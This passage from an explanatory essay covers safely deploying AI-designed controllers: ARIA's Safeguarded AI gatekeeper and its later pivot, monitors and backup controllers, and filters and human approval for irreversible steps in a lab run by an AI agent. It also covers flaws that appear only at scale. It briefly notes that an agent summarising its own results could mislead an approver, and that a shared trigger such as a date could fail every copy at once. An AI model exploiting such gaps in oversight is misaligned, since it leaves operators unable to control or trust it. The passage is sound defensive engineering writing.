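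Each stage in Omohundro's plan produces the checks for the next, so if the first system gets a requirement wrong, the error can pass into the second system's specification, much as the error in Perkin-Elmer's template passed into Hubble's mirror. Each stage therefore needs evidence from outside the previous stage, such as a specification written by people or a measurement.

The third proposal came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would put the Guaranteed Safe AI framework into practice. AI systems would help experts write the safety requirements and a model of the equipment, then train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the requirements.

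Dalrymple's plan also covers situations where the proof fails. Control would then pass to a backup policy, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of conditions. Monitoring software would compare incoming data with the model and warn the operators if the two disagreed. On the cart, the monitoring could reveal the wet floor the first time the brakes worked less well than predicted, perhaps during an ordinary stop far from the wall.

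The first demonstrations were planned for fields with settled science, detailed measurements and an existing controller for comparison, such as balancing an electricity grid. These are sensible places to start, but success in them would be weak evidence about the first operation of a new kind of machine, which has no existing controller and few measurements.

### What became of the gatekeeper

ARIA has since moved the programme away from this plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without special training. ARIA therefore cancelled the part of the programme that would have provided that training. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects that would have applied the method to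 physical systems. It let smaller projects already under way, such as one on the supply of medicines, run to their scheduled end.

The £59 million programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking proofs, and on computer security, where eight new projects share £22 million. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives another reason for the change, that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan still mentions attempting systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller when the tools are ready. The programme ends in late 2027.

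None of these reasons is evidence that a gatekeeper would fail on a physical machine. But the programme best placed to try one at scale has postponed the trial, and the idea remains largely untested outside software.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

All these methods are easiest to apply to a machine that is safe once it stops, like the cart. An aircraft in flight can't stop safely, so its fallback controller must be able to fly and land it. With the tall plasma in TCV, a fallback controller would have had less than a millisecond to take over.

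The proof by Zhou and colleagues assumes that the trusted program can find a safe next step from every state the system reaches, which is a stronger condition than staying within the limits. Suppose a battery must be at least half full at midnight and can gain 10% of its capacity per hour. At ten in the evening, a charge of 20% breaks no rule, but the battery can reach only 40% by midnight. A guard that checked only the present charge would step in too late for the trusted program to meet the midnight requirement.

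For some AI-designed machines, nobody may know of a simple controller that works. The guard then has nothing to switch to, and the gatekeeper has no backup policy. The remaining choices are to prove the AI controller itself safe or to ask for a different machine. Asking for a different machine may be easier than it sounds. When Degrave and colleagues gave their learning program only the goal of holding the plasma's position and current, it produced a rounder plasma that did not have the vertical instability. A buyer can require that a simple, trusted controller be able to bring the machine to safety from every state that the AI controller may enter.

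### Steps that cannot be undone

A guard that takes over after an irreversible step is too late, so the step must be approved or blocked beforehand. The Duke laboratory restricts several such steps. Switching off the trap's electric field loses all the ions, so it needs a person's approval. The filter blocks any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, which is the strongest protection because it does not depend on the filter.

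A person's approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If the agent wrote the request, the script and the summary of earlier results, the person needs at least one reading that did not pass through the agent.

Engineers can sometimes make an irreversible step smaller. They can fill an AI-designed chemical plant with water before they use anything reactive, as reactor crews do before they load fuel. They can also put the irreversible steps last, when they have the most evidence. But engineers cannot divide some steps, such as a satellite launch. For these, release in stages ends at the hold point before the step, and the decision to proceed rests on evidence from proofs, measurements and simulations.

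### Flaws that appear only at full scale

Stages are useful only if the early ones reveal something about the later ones. At 1 metre per second, the cart stops in 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres. An engineer who multiplied this by ten would expect it to stop in 3 metres at full speed, a quarter of the true distance. An engineer who used the formula would get the correct 12 metres, and could also discover the wet floor early, because at 2 metres per second the cart would take 1.2 metres to stop instead of 0.8. A slow test is therefore informative when theory relates its results to those of the fast test and the instruments are accurate enough to detect a difference.

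Suppose the brakes overheat and fade, but only above 8 metres per second. Slower tests would not reveal this, because their measurements would match the formula. The engineers can still limit the damage by raising the speed in small steps and leaving much more room than the formula requires at each step. They should also trigger the guard deliberately at every new speed, because it depends on the same brakes.

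This fails if crossing the threshold has an effect too violent for any safety margin to contain. A chemical reaction may run away only in a large tank, which loses heat more slowly for its volume than a small one. If the runaway reaction could destroy the building, a trial in a small tank does not show that the large one is safe, and neither does adding a guard whose cooling system has never been tested with that much heat. Engineers then need a model that predicts the threshold, and they need to test the model on both sides of a similar threshold that is harmless to cross.

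Installing a controller on more machines is also a form of scaling up. A controller that has a dangerous fault on average once every 10,000 hours has about a 90% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour trial without one. If a company then installs 1,000 copies, one of them will have the fault about every ten hours. A trigger common to all the copies, such as a particular date, could affect every machine on the same day. The company can release a few copies first and wait, but it must also keep the old controllers in working order in case the new ones all fail at once.
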